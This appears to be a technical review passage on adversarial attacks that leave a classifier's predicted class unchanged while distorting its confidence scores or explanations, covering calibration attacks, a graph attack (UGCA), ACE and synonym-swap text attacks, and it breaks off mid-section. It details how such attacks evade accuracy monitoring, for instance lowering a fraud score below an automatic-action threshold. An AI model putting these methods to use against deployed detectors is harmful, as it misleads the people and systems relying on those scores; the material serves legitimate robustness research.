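# Keeping the predicted class fixed during an adversarial attack: reranking, recovery losses and measured attack strength

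## Predicted classes, confidence and attacks that leave the class alone

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or one of a hundred kinds of object for a photograph. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input, usually a small one, that spoils the output. Most research covers attacks that make the classifier pick a wrong class. A smaller body of work covers attacks that keep the predicted class the same and distort something else in the output, most often the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that class. These attacks are difficult because the changes that lower confidence often change the predicted class too, which the attack is not allowed to do.

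### Probabilities, confidence and margin

For each input, most modern classifiers produce a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives a toy table of nine inputs and three classes, cat, dog and toad. One row has 0.05 for cat, 0.51 for dog and 0.44 for toad. The predicted class is dog, because dog has the highest probability. The true class, the one the input belongs to, is cat, so the prediction is wrong.

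The confidence of this prediction is the probability of the predicted class, 0.51. Its margin is the highest probability minus the second highest, 0.51 − 0.44 = 0.07. The smaller the margin, the more easily the predicted class changes. Moving 0.04 of probability from dog to toad would put toad ahead by 0.48 to 0.47. In another row of the table, cat has 0.63 and dog 0.34, so moving 0.04 from cat to dog would leave cat as the predicted class. Confidence is only a rough guide to the margin. With three classes and a confidence of 0.51, the second-highest probability can be anywhere from 0.245 to 0.49, so the margin can range from 0.265 down to 0.02.

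The label constraint requires the perturbed input to receive the same predicted class as the original: ŷ(x̃) = ŷ(x), where x is the original input, x̃ the perturbed input and ŷ the predicted class. Like the earlier arithmetic, the constraint does not involve the true class. For the row above, an attacker who obeys it has to keep the prediction at "dog", even though that is wrong. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024), a study of image classifiers, therefore attacks both correctly classified and misclassified inputs.

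If an attack leaves the predicted class of every input unchanged, accuracy on the whole test set is also unchanged. But accuracy can stay the same even when predicted classes change, for example if one correct prediction becomes wrong and one wrong prediction becomes correct. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the attack kept the predicted class fixed for each input.

### Other things called a label flip

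"Label flip" here means a change in the predicted class caused by perturbing the input. The term needs a definition because related research uses similar words for different events.

An attack can change an image's true class while the predicted class stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but the classifiers they tested still predicted 3, which was now wrong. They also attacked a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its original, correct prediction on 87% of test images under any perturbation up to a set size. On perturbed images within that limit, the model agreed with human readers 60% of the time when an algorithm had made the images and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand.

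Keeping the predicted class constant doesn't guarantee that the input keeps its meaning. An attack on confidence also needs the true class to stay the same, because otherwise the lower confidence might be appropriate. Either the limit on the size of the perturbation or some fact about the domain has to ensure this. For example, a fraudulent account remains fraudulent whatever other accounts it sends money to.

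Elsewhere, "label flipping" means corrupting training data by changing the class labels of some examples but not the examples themselves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term this way in its taxonomy of attacks, as do Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. They give the example of the Karate Club graph, a small social network on which changing a single training label can cut a model's accuracy by 50%. The attacks discussed here instead target a model that has already been trained, and they don't change its parameters.

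### Calibration and expected calibration error

A confidence score is useful to the extent that it matches how often the classifier is right. A model is calibrated if, for every value of c, a proportion c of the predictions made with confidence c are correct. For example, seven out of ten predictions made with confidence 0.7 should be right. If only four are, the model is overconfident at that level.

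The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is how many there are, and n is the total number of predictions.

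Suppose a three-class model makes ten predictions, split into two bins by confidence, up to 0.5 and above 0.5. The lower bin holds predictions with confidences 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.49, of which two are right. The upper bin holds predictions with confidences 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, of which four are right. An attacker then lowers the predicted class's probability to 0.55 for each prediction in the upper bin. The predicted classes stay the same, because a class with probability above 0.5 is always the most probable.

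| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.5, before the attack | 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.5, after the attack | 5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Before the attack, ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. After it, ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15, three times as high, while accuracy is still six out of ten. This is a small example of a calibration attack, which makes confidence misleading while keeping the predicted class fixed. Lowering confidence in the predicted class, as here, is an underconfidence attack, and raising it is an overconfidence attack.

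ECE has well-known faults that matter whenever it is used to score an attack. Its value depends on how the predictions are binned. If the ten original predictions all go into one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60 and ECE is zero, because overconfidence in one half of the data cancels underconfidence in the other. A model can also have a low ECE without being good. In Pavlovic's example, a model that labels each of ten animals "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero because seven of them are cats.

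The standard version also leaves out every probability except the highest. A variant, class-wise ECE, computes the error separately for each class's probabilities and then averages over classes. The two can give different values for the same predictions, so a result proved for one may not hold for the other.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker can see

An attacker with no limits could replace the input with a different one, which would show nothing about the model. Attacks therefore work within a perturbation budget. For images, the budget is normally a bound, written ε, on the distance between the original and perturbed images. One common version limits how much any single pixel value can change. For graphs, the budget is the number of edges the attacker can change.

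Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who typically can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Some black-box attackers receive the probabilities and others just the predicted class. This difference matters a lot for attacks on confidence, because an attacker who never sees a confidence score can't directly tell whether it has changed. Obadinma and colleagues ran their attacks in both settings, using an established query-based method for black-box attacks and a gradient-based one for white-box attacks.

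White-box access is powerful, but few real attackers have it. NIST studies it anyway because it tests a system against the worst case.

The main practical benefit of using a probability is its gradient, which lists how fast the probability changes as each part of the input changes. Multiplying one of these slopes by the size of a proposed change gives a first-order estimate of the effect without running the model on the changed input. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the candidate changes, whereas exact answers would take a separate run for each. The estimate treats the model as a straight line near the current input, which is often good enough for a tiny change in a pixel, but graphs do not allow tiny changes.

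### Classifying one node of a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes might be bank accounts and the edges transactions, or the nodes might be research papers and the edges citations. The adjacency matrix A records the edges. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. Adding an edge changes an entry by +1 and removing one changes it by −1, and fractional changes are not possible.

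Each node also carries features, such as the words in a paper. Node classification is the task of predicting a class for every node when the true class is known for only some of them. A graph neural network does this by message passing. It repeatedly combines each node's representation with those of its neighbours, then computes class probabilities from the result. A node's prediction therefore depends on which nodes it is connected to, and an attacker can change the prediction without changing the node's own features.

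A simplified network, without the learned weights and several layers of a real one, shows how added edges can lower confidence before they change the predicted class. Each paper has one feature, the share of its technical terms that come from biology, and the probability of the class "biology" is the average of that feature over the paper and its neighbours. A paper with a value of 0.9 has two neighbours with values 0.9 and 0.6. The average is 2.4 / 3 = 0.80, so the predicted class is biology with confidence 0.80. Adding an edge to a physics paper with a value of 0 lowers the average to 2.4 / 4 = 0.60. The predicted class is still biology, but confidence has dropped by 0.20. A second edge of the same kind lowers the average to 2.4 / 5 = 0.48, which changes the predicted class to physics.

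The first-order estimate can go through the same example. For a node's probability p and a change ΔAᵢⱼ to one entry of the matrix it is

Δp ≈ (∂p / ∂Aᵢⱼ) · ΔAᵢⱼ

To calculate a slope, we let the first new edge have any weight w between 0 and 1. The probability is then 2.4 / (3 + w), and its slope at w = 0 is −2.4 / 9, or about −0.27. The estimate for a whole edge is therefore 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53. It correctly predicts a decrease but is 0.07 below the true value of 0.60. That error would be harmless for a paper with a wide margin, but could badly mislead an attacker where the margin is thin.

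*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for this setting, the Unified Graph Calibration Attack (UGCA). UGCA targets one node at a time and adds or removes only edges that touch that node, on the reasoning that a fraudster controls only his own transactions. It assumes white-box access and ranks candidate changes partly by the margin they would leave.

### Why anyone would keep the class

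Attackers keep the predicted classes fixed to avoid detection. People who run a classifier watch its accuracy and may retrain or withdraw it if accuracy drops. NIST similarly notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal training-data attacks that degrade a model's overall performance. An attack that changes no predicted class doesn't affect those metrics, though it may well be detectable in other ways.

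Many systems act on confidence scores, so an attack that conceals itself by leaving the predicted class unchanged can still have an effect. Dang and colleagues describe a fraudster who links an account to both fraudulent and legitimate users, which lowers the account's fraud score from 99% to 60%. The predicted class is still "fraud", but the score is too low for automatic action, so a human has to review the case, which delays the response.

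That example is hypothetical, but systems of the kind it assumes do exist. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that passes its uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than any optimisation method. They were presumably trying to evade the detector, not to skew its confidence. The case therefore shows that some attacks do produce uncertain results in practice, but not whether any attackers intend this.

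Overconfidence causes harm when people act on the scores. Obadinma and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which people relied more on a system when it reported high confidence, and in which a few confidently wrong answers damaged trust. Their own experiments use measures such as ECE and do not test how the skewed scores affect decisions. The harm is therefore plausible, but how much of it a given rise in ECE would cause depends on how people or programs use the scores.

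The same logic applies to explanations. Many tools list the pixels, words or edges that contributed most to a prediction, and an auditor may use that list to check that the model is using sensible evidence. An attacker who can rearrange the list without changing the predicted class can make a biased decision look well founded or a sound one look arbitrary. If the class changed too, the auditor would see an explanation of a different decision.

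## Why attacks on confidence flip the class by accident

Lowering confidence moves probability from the predicted class to the other classes. If the runner-up gains enough, it becomes the predicted class and the attack breaks the label constraint. Attacks that raise confidence rarely have this problem, because the predicted class's lead usually grows.

### The two objectives

Obadinma and colleagues use a separate objective for each direction. Let k be the class that the model predicts for the original input, and pₖ(x̃) the probability it gives that class on the perturbed input x̃. Their underconfidence attack minimises

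pₖ(x̃) − max pⱼ(x̃), over all classes j other than k

and their overconfidence attack minimises

1 − pₖ(x̃)

Both are subject to the label constraint, ŷ(x̃) = ŷ(x).

The underconfidence objective equals the margin as long as k is still the predicted class. It is zero at the decision boundary, where k ties with another class, and negative once the other class is ahead. For example, probabilities of 0.48 for k and 0.47 for the other class give 0.01, whereas 0.45 and 0.50 give −0.05. Because the attack minimises this objective, flipping the class improves the score, and only the separate constraint rules it out. An attack that does well on this objective ends right beside the boundary, where a small error is enough to cross it.

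The overconfidence objective instead works against a flip. As pₖ rises, the other classes share less probability, and once pₖ passes 0.5 none of them can exceed it. Below 0.5 a flip is still possible, for example if probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 become 0.42, 0.58 and 0, but the objective doesn't favour that outcome.

Obadinma and colleagues illustrated the contrast with a network they had trained to tell bicycles from trains. They plotted its internal representations of 200 test images before and after each attack. The overconfidence attack pulled the two classes far apart, while the underconfidence attack mixed them together and left most points close to the boundary. The plots reduce many dimensions to two, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure distance.

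Their white-box attack takes repeated gradient steps. The strongest steps tended to change the class, so they discarded part of each update and tuned how much to discard. The overconfidence attack worked best when they discarded 20%. The underconfidence attack worked best at 95%, even though it was run on images, where steps can be small.

### Why whole edges make flips more likely

An attacker who overshoots on an image can go back and take a smaller step. On a graph the smallest step is one edge.

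In the earlier biology example, the second added edge lowered confidence from 0.60 to 0.48 and changed the class. If the attacker could give that edge a weight of 0.75, the average would be 2.4 / 4.75, or about 0.505, and the class would still be biology. With whole edges of this kind, the attacker has to stop at 0.60 to keep the class fixed.

Whole edges also rule out applying gradient ascent directly to the adjacency matrix, as *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (2018) points out. The usual way round is to let the gradient choose an edge and then change that edge completely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, introduced a widely used version, the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA). It was designed to cause misclassification, and it repeats four steps:

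1. Compute the gradient of the target node's classification loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
2. Set aside impossible changes, such as adding an edge that already exists.
3. Pick the pair of nodes with the largest absolute gradient among those that remain.
4. Add the edge if the gradient is positive, or remove it if the gradient is negative.

The size of the gradient affects which edge FGA picks, but not how far the graph moves.

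When FGA could change only edges touching the target node, it needed an average of 3.2 changes to make a standard graph network misclassify a paper in the citation network Cora, and 3.9 in Citeseer, another citation network. Each change therefore covered very roughly a third or a quarter of the distance to the class boundary. Nodes that started close to the boundary presumably needed only one. These figures are a loose guide to attacks on a fixed model, because Chen and colleagues retrained the network on the altered graph before testing it.

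The size of the step also depends on how many neighbours a node has. In a network of political blogs with about 26 links per blog, FGA needed nearly nine changes on average, even with each failed attempt counted as only 20 changes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network's density. This fits the averaging example, since one new neighbour among 26 shifts the average much less than one among three. Accidental flips should therefore be most common on sparsely connected nodes, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this, because they counted a flip as a success.

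### The naive graph attack

Dang and colleagues first put the two objectives of Obadinma and colleagues into FGA. At each step, this naive attack computes the gradient of the chosen objective and changes the most influential edge touching the target node, until the budget runs out.

In a preliminary study on a calibrated graph network, the overconfidence version of the attack pushed confidence close to 1. A large share of the underconfidence version's runs ended with no perturbation, mainly on nodes with confidence around 0.55. Even the successful runs left confidence well above the lowest possible value.

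A node with confidence 0.55 can have a runner-up class with a probability as high as 0.45. Moving slightly more than 0.05 of probability from the predicted class to the runner-up then flips the prediction, and in the biology example a single edge moved 0.20. So the first edge can break the constraint. If the attack then discards that edge and stops, it returns the original graph.

This is the likely explanation, though the paper is not fully consistent about it. The text describes label changes as ending the attack early, but the pseudocode for the naive attack doesn't check the predicted class and would return the altered graph even after a flip. The experiments presumably included a check that the pseudocode omits.

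The way the naive attack chooses edges makes the problem worse near the boundary, because the edge that lowers the objective most is also the one most likely to flip the class. Suppose a node has a margin of 0.10, and three candidate edges would reduce it by 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03. The attack picks the first edge, and the class flips. The second would have kept the class and left a margin of only 0.02.

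### A two-way tie is not the lowest confidence

Dang and colleagues also object to the margin as a target. A small margin means that two classes are close together, but it doesn't mean that confidence is as low as it could be. With C classes, confidence is lowest when every class has probability 1/C, which is called a uniform output. With seven classes, that is about 0.14. A two-way tie, with 0.5 for each of two classes and nothing for the rest, has confidence 0.5. The margin is zero in both cases, so an attack that minimises the margin has no reason to go on from the tie to the uniform output. (With only two classes, the tie and the uniform output are the same thing.)

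The image results fit this objection. Obadinma and colleagues ran their black-box underconfidence attack on datasets with 43, 100 and 101 classes, where a uniform output would mean confidence of about 0.01 or 0.02. Average confidence after the attack was between 0.40 and 0.61, depending on the model and dataset, which is much closer to the 0.5 of a two-way tie. The averages below 0.5 show that, for at least some images, some probability had reached classes beyond the top two. The attack also had a limited number of queries, so the choice of objective may not be the only reason confidence stayed well above uniform.

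### Aiming for the uniform output

For underconfidence attacks, UGCA replaces the margin with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's output with the uniform output:

L = Σₖ pₖ · log(C · pₖ)

where the logarithm is natural and the sum runs over all C classes. L is zero for the uniform output and log C when one class has all the probability. For the two-way tie among seven classes it is log 3.5, or about 1.25, so the attack still has something to gain there.

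The gradient with respect to the adjacency matrix A is

∂L/∂A = Σₖ (log(C · pₖ) + 1) · ∂pₖ/∂A

Dang and colleagues argue that this gradient makes flips harder because a class with low probability gets a small coefficient, log(C · pₖ) + 1, so its probability should change only slightly.

This explanation is wrong because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the "+1" terms cancel. The effective coefficient is log(C · pₖ), which is large and negative for an unlikely class. With seven classes, a probability of 0.001 has a coefficient of about −5, compared with about +1 for a probability of 0.40. Very unlikely classes often do contribute little to the total, because in a standard classifier a tiny probability barely moves when the network's raw scores change, whatever the objective.

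A better reason to expect fewer flips is how each objective changes when a small amount of probability moves from the predicted class m to the runner-up n. Per unit moved, the KL objective falls by log(pₘ / pₙ), while the margin objective falls by 2 because the top probability drops and the second rises by the same amount.

| Predicted class | Runner-up | Fall in margin objective | Fall in KL objective |
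|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.05 |

Moving probability from the predicted class to the runner-up lowers the margin objective at the same rate everywhere, including right next to the boundary. It lowers the KL objective quickly when the predicted class is far ahead but hardly at all near a tie, where moving probability to the classes further behind lowers it more. If the other five classes in the last row have 0.044 each, moving probability from the predicted class to one of them lowers the KL objective by about 2.21 per unit, over forty times as much as moving it to the runner-up.

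Flips can still happen. If changing an edge moves 0.03 of probability from the predicted class to one of the trailing classes, the predicted class drops from 0.40 to 0.37, behind the runner-up's 0.38. The KL objective doesn't depend on which class was originally on top, so its value stays the same if the top two probabilities swap from 0.40 and 0.38 to 0.38 and 0.40. The attack also changes whole edges, so a step can be large even when the gradient near the boundary is weak. UGCA therefore needs other mechanisms to enforce the label constraint.

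### Near-uniform outputs with the class intact

Confidence can fall far below the 50% of a two-way tie without a flip. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) slightly perturb a photograph of a Samoyed that a network classifies correctly with 40.1% confidence. The network still predicts Samoyed, but with 2.3% confidence. An ordinary adversarial attack with the same limit on the perturbation makes it predict "Eskimo" with 76% confidence. Since Samoyed is still the top class at 2.3%, the probability must be spread over at least 44 classes. A uniform output over the dataset's 1,000 classes would give each one 0.1%.

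Their inverse adversarial attack minimises the sum of two losses. One is the usual classification loss, which pulls the output towards the true class. The other, multiplied by a weight λ, pulls it towards the uniform output. At the exact minimum, the true class is ahead of every other class by

1 / (1 + λ)

With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class has probability 0.25 and each of the others about 0.083. The true class therefore always ranks first at the minimum, which neither the margin nor the KL objective ensures by itself.

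A real search only gets near the minimum, however, and a larger λ leaves less room for error. Cheng and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 10 on a ten-class image dataset and settled on 5. Higher values lowered both confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 classes, a λ of 5 would put the minimum at about 17% confidence, so the Samoyed image must have come from a much larger λ or from a search that didn't settle at the minimum.

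The attack also preserves the true class instead of the predicted class. These are the same for correctly classified images. But in another example, a network labels a mosque "water tower" with 67.2% confidence, and the attack changes the prediction to the correct class with 4.7% confidence, which counts as a flip under the label constraint used here.

### Which direction is easier

Cheng and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is easier to cause than underconfidence, because a signed calibration score reached 0.85 under an ordinary adversarial attack and always stayed closer to zero under their own attack. But the ordinary attack was free to change the class, and a confidently wrong prediction counts as overconfidence. The comparison therefore mostly shows that attacks harm calibration more without a label constraint. The preprint is also unfinished, and its tables comparing the inverse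 attack with Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack are empty.

Obadinma and colleagues found that confidence was easier to lower than to raise when the class was held fixed. They took images with confidence near 80% or 90% and counted the queries an attack needed to move it ten percentage points up or down. For one network on a dataset of 100 classes, lowering confidence from about 90% took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. From about 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. Part of the gap at 90% is probably because the attack has to raise confidence almost to 100%.

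The images in that test never came close to the decision boundary. When confidence drops from 80% to 70%, the predicted class still leads by at least 40 points. The graph attack of Dang and colleagues failed mostly at around 55% confidence, where changing one edge could erase the whole lead. The two results are compatible if lowering confidence is easy while the predicted class is well ahead and becomes difficult only as the runner-up gets close.

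## Rejection tests, penalties and projected gradients

The simplest way to keep the predicted class fixed is to check it after every change and undo any change that flips it. Some attacks instead add a penalty for altering the output, or use gradients to avoid directions that would affect the class. Only the check guarantees that the class stays the same, but an attack that relies on it can run out of acceptable changes.

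### Keeping only the changes that pass

Obadinma and colleagues built their black-box attack on Square Attack, an existing method that alters randomly placed squares of pixels and uses no gradients. Their version starts from the original image x, with predicted class k, and repeats four steps:

1. Propose a new perturbation within the budget ε.
2. Run the model on the perturbed image to get its class probabilities.
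3. Compute the loss, which is the underconfidence or overconfidence objective given earlier.
4. Keep the new image if the loss has fallen and the predicted class is still k. Otherwise return to the previous image.

The attack stops once the loss is below 0.01, or after 1,000 rounds. For an underconfidence attack, a loss of 0.01 means the predicted class leads by one percentage point.

With the class test in step 4, the result always has the original class k, because the search starts from an image with class k and moves only to other images with class k. At worst, it returns the original image unchanged. The test needs no extra model evaluations, since the probabilities in step 2 already show the class. However, Obadinma and colleagues had to remove Square Attack's usual starting perturbation, which tended to change the class before the search began.

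A rejected proposal wastes one query, but the next one is random and may pass. The search can still stall because it never accepts a higher loss, even when that would lead to a lower one later, and because fewer proposals pass the class test as the margin shrinks.

The same test worked poorly in the white-box version of the attack, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that improves the loss, brings the image back within the budget if needed, and repeats. Obadinma and colleagues found that rejecting steps that flipped the predicted class blocked many of these updates. Each step was large, about 40% of the budget. PGD is also normally deterministic, so after a rejection it computes the same gradient from the same image and repeats the failed step.

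This is probably why discarding part of each update helped. If the attack picks the discarded entries at random and leaves the rest at full size, discarding 95% cuts the expected first-order effect of a step to a twentieth. Random discarding also makes each attempt different. But smaller steps only make flips less likely, so the attack can't guarantee that the predicted class stays fixed unless it tests the class afterwards. The paper doesn't state whether the white-box attack still does this.

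The white-box underconfidence attack raised ECE less than the black-box one on two of the three datasets. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to losing the strongest updates, but the white-box attack's limit of ten steps may also have contributed.

### Retrying with a smaller step

An attacker who knows a useful direction can keep it and shorten the step. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) does this in its Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). The attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, so that the classifier ends up more confident when it is wrong.

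Let κ be the confidence score and ∇κ its gradient with respect to the image. ACE takes a single step:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇κ) if the prediction is correct

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇κ) if the prediction is wrong

where sign replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1. If the step changes the predicted class, ACE halves ε and tries again from the original image. It makes up to 15 tries, the last with a step 1/16,384 of the original size. If that also flips the class, ACE returns the original image.

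Halving ε is quick but can make the step much smaller than necessary. Suppose ε starts at 0.05 and the class flips at any step above 0.026. ACE rejects 0.05 and accepts 0.025, which is almost the largest step possible. If the class instead flips at any step above 0.024, ACE also rejects 0.025 and accepts 0.0125, about half the largest possible step. Galil and El-Yaniv expected a more gradual reduction with more tries to work better, but they didn't tune either setting.

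ACE's rejection test needs only the predicted class. In the black-box version, the gradient comes from a group of stand-in models and the attacker queries the target model only for labels, so ACE works on systems that don't expose probabilities. Obadinma and colleagues' acceptance rule doesn't work on them, because it requires checking whether the loss has fallen. ACE does need the true class to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence, which Galil and El-Yaniv list as a weakness. They suggest that another accurate model could supply a good guess.

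They measured the damage by supposing that a model answers only when its confidence is above some threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. The average selective risk over all levels of coverage summarises how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These are the black-box results on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

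| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Average selective risk before | Average selective risk after | Average step used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 7.0% | 45.7% | 0.021 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.67% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 0.029 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 9.0% | 31.8% | 0.025 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 6.7% | 36.0% | 0.027 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 8.1% | 29.8% | 0.026 |

Accuracy is identical to two decimal places because ACE tested every image. ResNet50 suffered most, probably because the stand-ins were ten other ResNet50 models. Because of the label constraint, ACE used only about half of the permitted step on average (last column).

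White-box access made the attack much stronger. With ε = 0.005, a tenth of the budget in the table, nearly all of EfficientNet's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. This is close to the worst possible result, because only 22.33% of all its predictions were wrong.

A bigger budget didn't always do more harm. When VGG16 answered more than 60% of inputs, its selective risk was higher after the black-box attack with ε = 0.005 than with ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that one large step may overshoot, and that several smaller steps, each with a fresh gradient, might fix this.

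One practical limit of the guarantee is that the model must give the same answer every time it is run on the same image. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked networks that use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of several runs. Accuracy changed slightly in these networks, for example from 71.58% to 71.72%, probably because the model's randomness means an image can pass the test once and fail it later.

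The other limit is rounding, because an ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness per colour, about 0.004 apart on the scale used here. Some of the experiments used steps of 0.0005 or less, most of which would disappear when the attacker saved the image. Larger changes would survive but be rounded, so the attacker should test the saved copy.

### Trying a different word

Text is discrete, so an attacker who can't use one word has to try another instead of making a smaller change. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced TextExplanationFooler, which replaces words with synonyms to change the explanation (a list of scores, one for each word) while keeping the prediction.

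The attack first blanks out each word separately and measures how much the explanation changes. It then works through the words from the most influential to the least, skipping very common ones such as "the". For each word, it takes 15 synonyms and drops those that are a different part of speech. It substitutes each remaining synonym into the text, runs the classifier, and rejects the synonym if the predicted class changes. From the synonyms that pass, it keeps the one that moves the explanation furthest from the original. The attack ends when it has replaced the permitted share of the words.

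Testing the class first saves work because the attack never computes an explanation for a text it is going to reject. The search still takes a lot of computation. For a news item of 45 words, the average length in one of the datasets, trying 15 synonyms for every word would take 675 runs of the classifier, on top of the 45 explanations for the initial ranking. The attack reduces this total by skipping some words and limiting the number of replacements.

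Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and six types of network, and it distorted explanations far more than random synonyms did. In one film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" lowered the correlation between the old and new word scores to 0.18. When they randomised one part of the attack at a time, choosing synonyms at random weakened it more than randomising the order in which words were replaced. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from comparing the candidates that pass the class test.

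A label constraint should be easier to satisfy in this setting than in an underconfidence attack, because an attack can change which words matter without the predicted class losing its lead, whereas lowering confidence far enough always removes that lead. In another example, a news item's probability for the class "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 while the correlation dropped to −0.07.

That example also shows that the class test does little to preserve meaning. One of the "synonym" substitutions replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", so the item is still world news but is about a different politician.

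Ivankay and colleagues also built a version of the attack that needs less computation. It uses a fixed list of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", which they compiled by running the full attack on other texts. This version still distorted explanations, but it makes no queries to the model it attacks, so it can't reject replacements that change the predicted class.

### Penalising changes in the output

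An attack can also treat a change of output as a cost. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their explanations matched a target of the attacker's choice. They could, for example, give a photograph of a dog the explanation that belonged to a photograph of a cat. Their attack uses gradient descent to minimise

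‖h(x̃) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²

where h(x̃) is the explanation of the altered image, hᵗ the target explanation, and g the model's output. The weight γ sets how much a change in the output counts against the attack.

A one-dimensional case shows the trade-off. Suppose a change of size s brings the explanation to within 1 − s of the target but also moves the output by s. The loss is (1 − s)² + γs², and it is lowest at

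s = 1 / (1 + γ)

With γ = 1, the attack goes halfway to the target and the output moves by 0.5. With γ = 99, the output moves by only 0.01, but the explanation hardly changes either. No finite weight makes the change in output exactly zero. The trade-off is usually much milder for real images, because they have many thousands of pixel values, and some changes to those values can affect the explanation a lot and the output very little.

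The right weight also depends on the units. In their main experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the explanation error by 10¹¹ and the output error by 10⁶, giving a γ of 0.00001. An explanation spread over tens of thousands of pixels has very small values at each pixel, and the squared errors are smaller still, so this small γ doesn't mean that they almost ignored the output.

Even a small penalty can hide a flip, because the penalty measures how far the output moves and takes no account of where the decision boundary is. Here are two cases in which only the top two probabilities change:

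| Top two classes before | Same classes after | Squared change in output | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 and 0.080 | 0.700 and 0.280 | 0.08 | Same |
| 0.410 and 0.400 | 0.404 and 0.406 | 0.000072 | Changed |

The change that keeps the class has a penalty over a thousand times larger than the change that flips it.

When the penalty is small compared with the margin, it guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. The class can flip only if the probabilities change enough to close the margin m between the top two classes. The smallest such change moves m/2 from the predicted class to the runner-up and has length m/√2, so any smaller change leaves the class unchanged.

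Dombrowski and colleagues ran their attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and every image kept its class. The median change in the output was around 0.001. A change of that size can flip the class only if the margin is below about 0.0014, and margins that small are rare. The result is convincing for the images they tested, but they established it by checking the classes after the attack.

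The attack also optimises a different network from the one it targets. Networks with the common ReLU activation function are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives that this attack needs are zero almost everywhere. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore optimised the image on a copy of the network with a smoother activation function, then tested the result on the original. Even if the penalty on the copy were zero, the original could predict a different class.

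This kind of penalty also doesn't suit calibration attacks, because it penalizes any change in confidence. A calibration attack needs a penalty that lets confidence change and applies only when another class is close to overtaking the predicted one.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, write the label constraint as a hard condition. Their attacker chooses a perturbation δ to

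maximise Dist(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x) and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where I is the explanation and Dist measures how different two explanations are. Under a penalty, a large enough improvement in the explanation can outweigh a flip. Here nothing can. The condition is also looser than Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty in one respect, since confidence can change freely as long as the class stays the same.

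A problem statement can impose a hard condition without specifying how the search will obey it. The paper later replaces the condition with a limit on how far the whole output may move, which guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if the limit is below m/√2. The algorithm the paper analyses then combines this limit with the attacker's objective in a single function, much as a penalty would.

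### Removing the part of the gradient that affects other labels

Penalties work badly when lowering one of the two terms raises the other. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) reports this problem for classifiers that can give an image several labels at once, such as "person", "bicycle" and "vehicle". Each label has its own probability and counts as present if that probability is above 0.5. The attacker wants to change some labels and keep the others.

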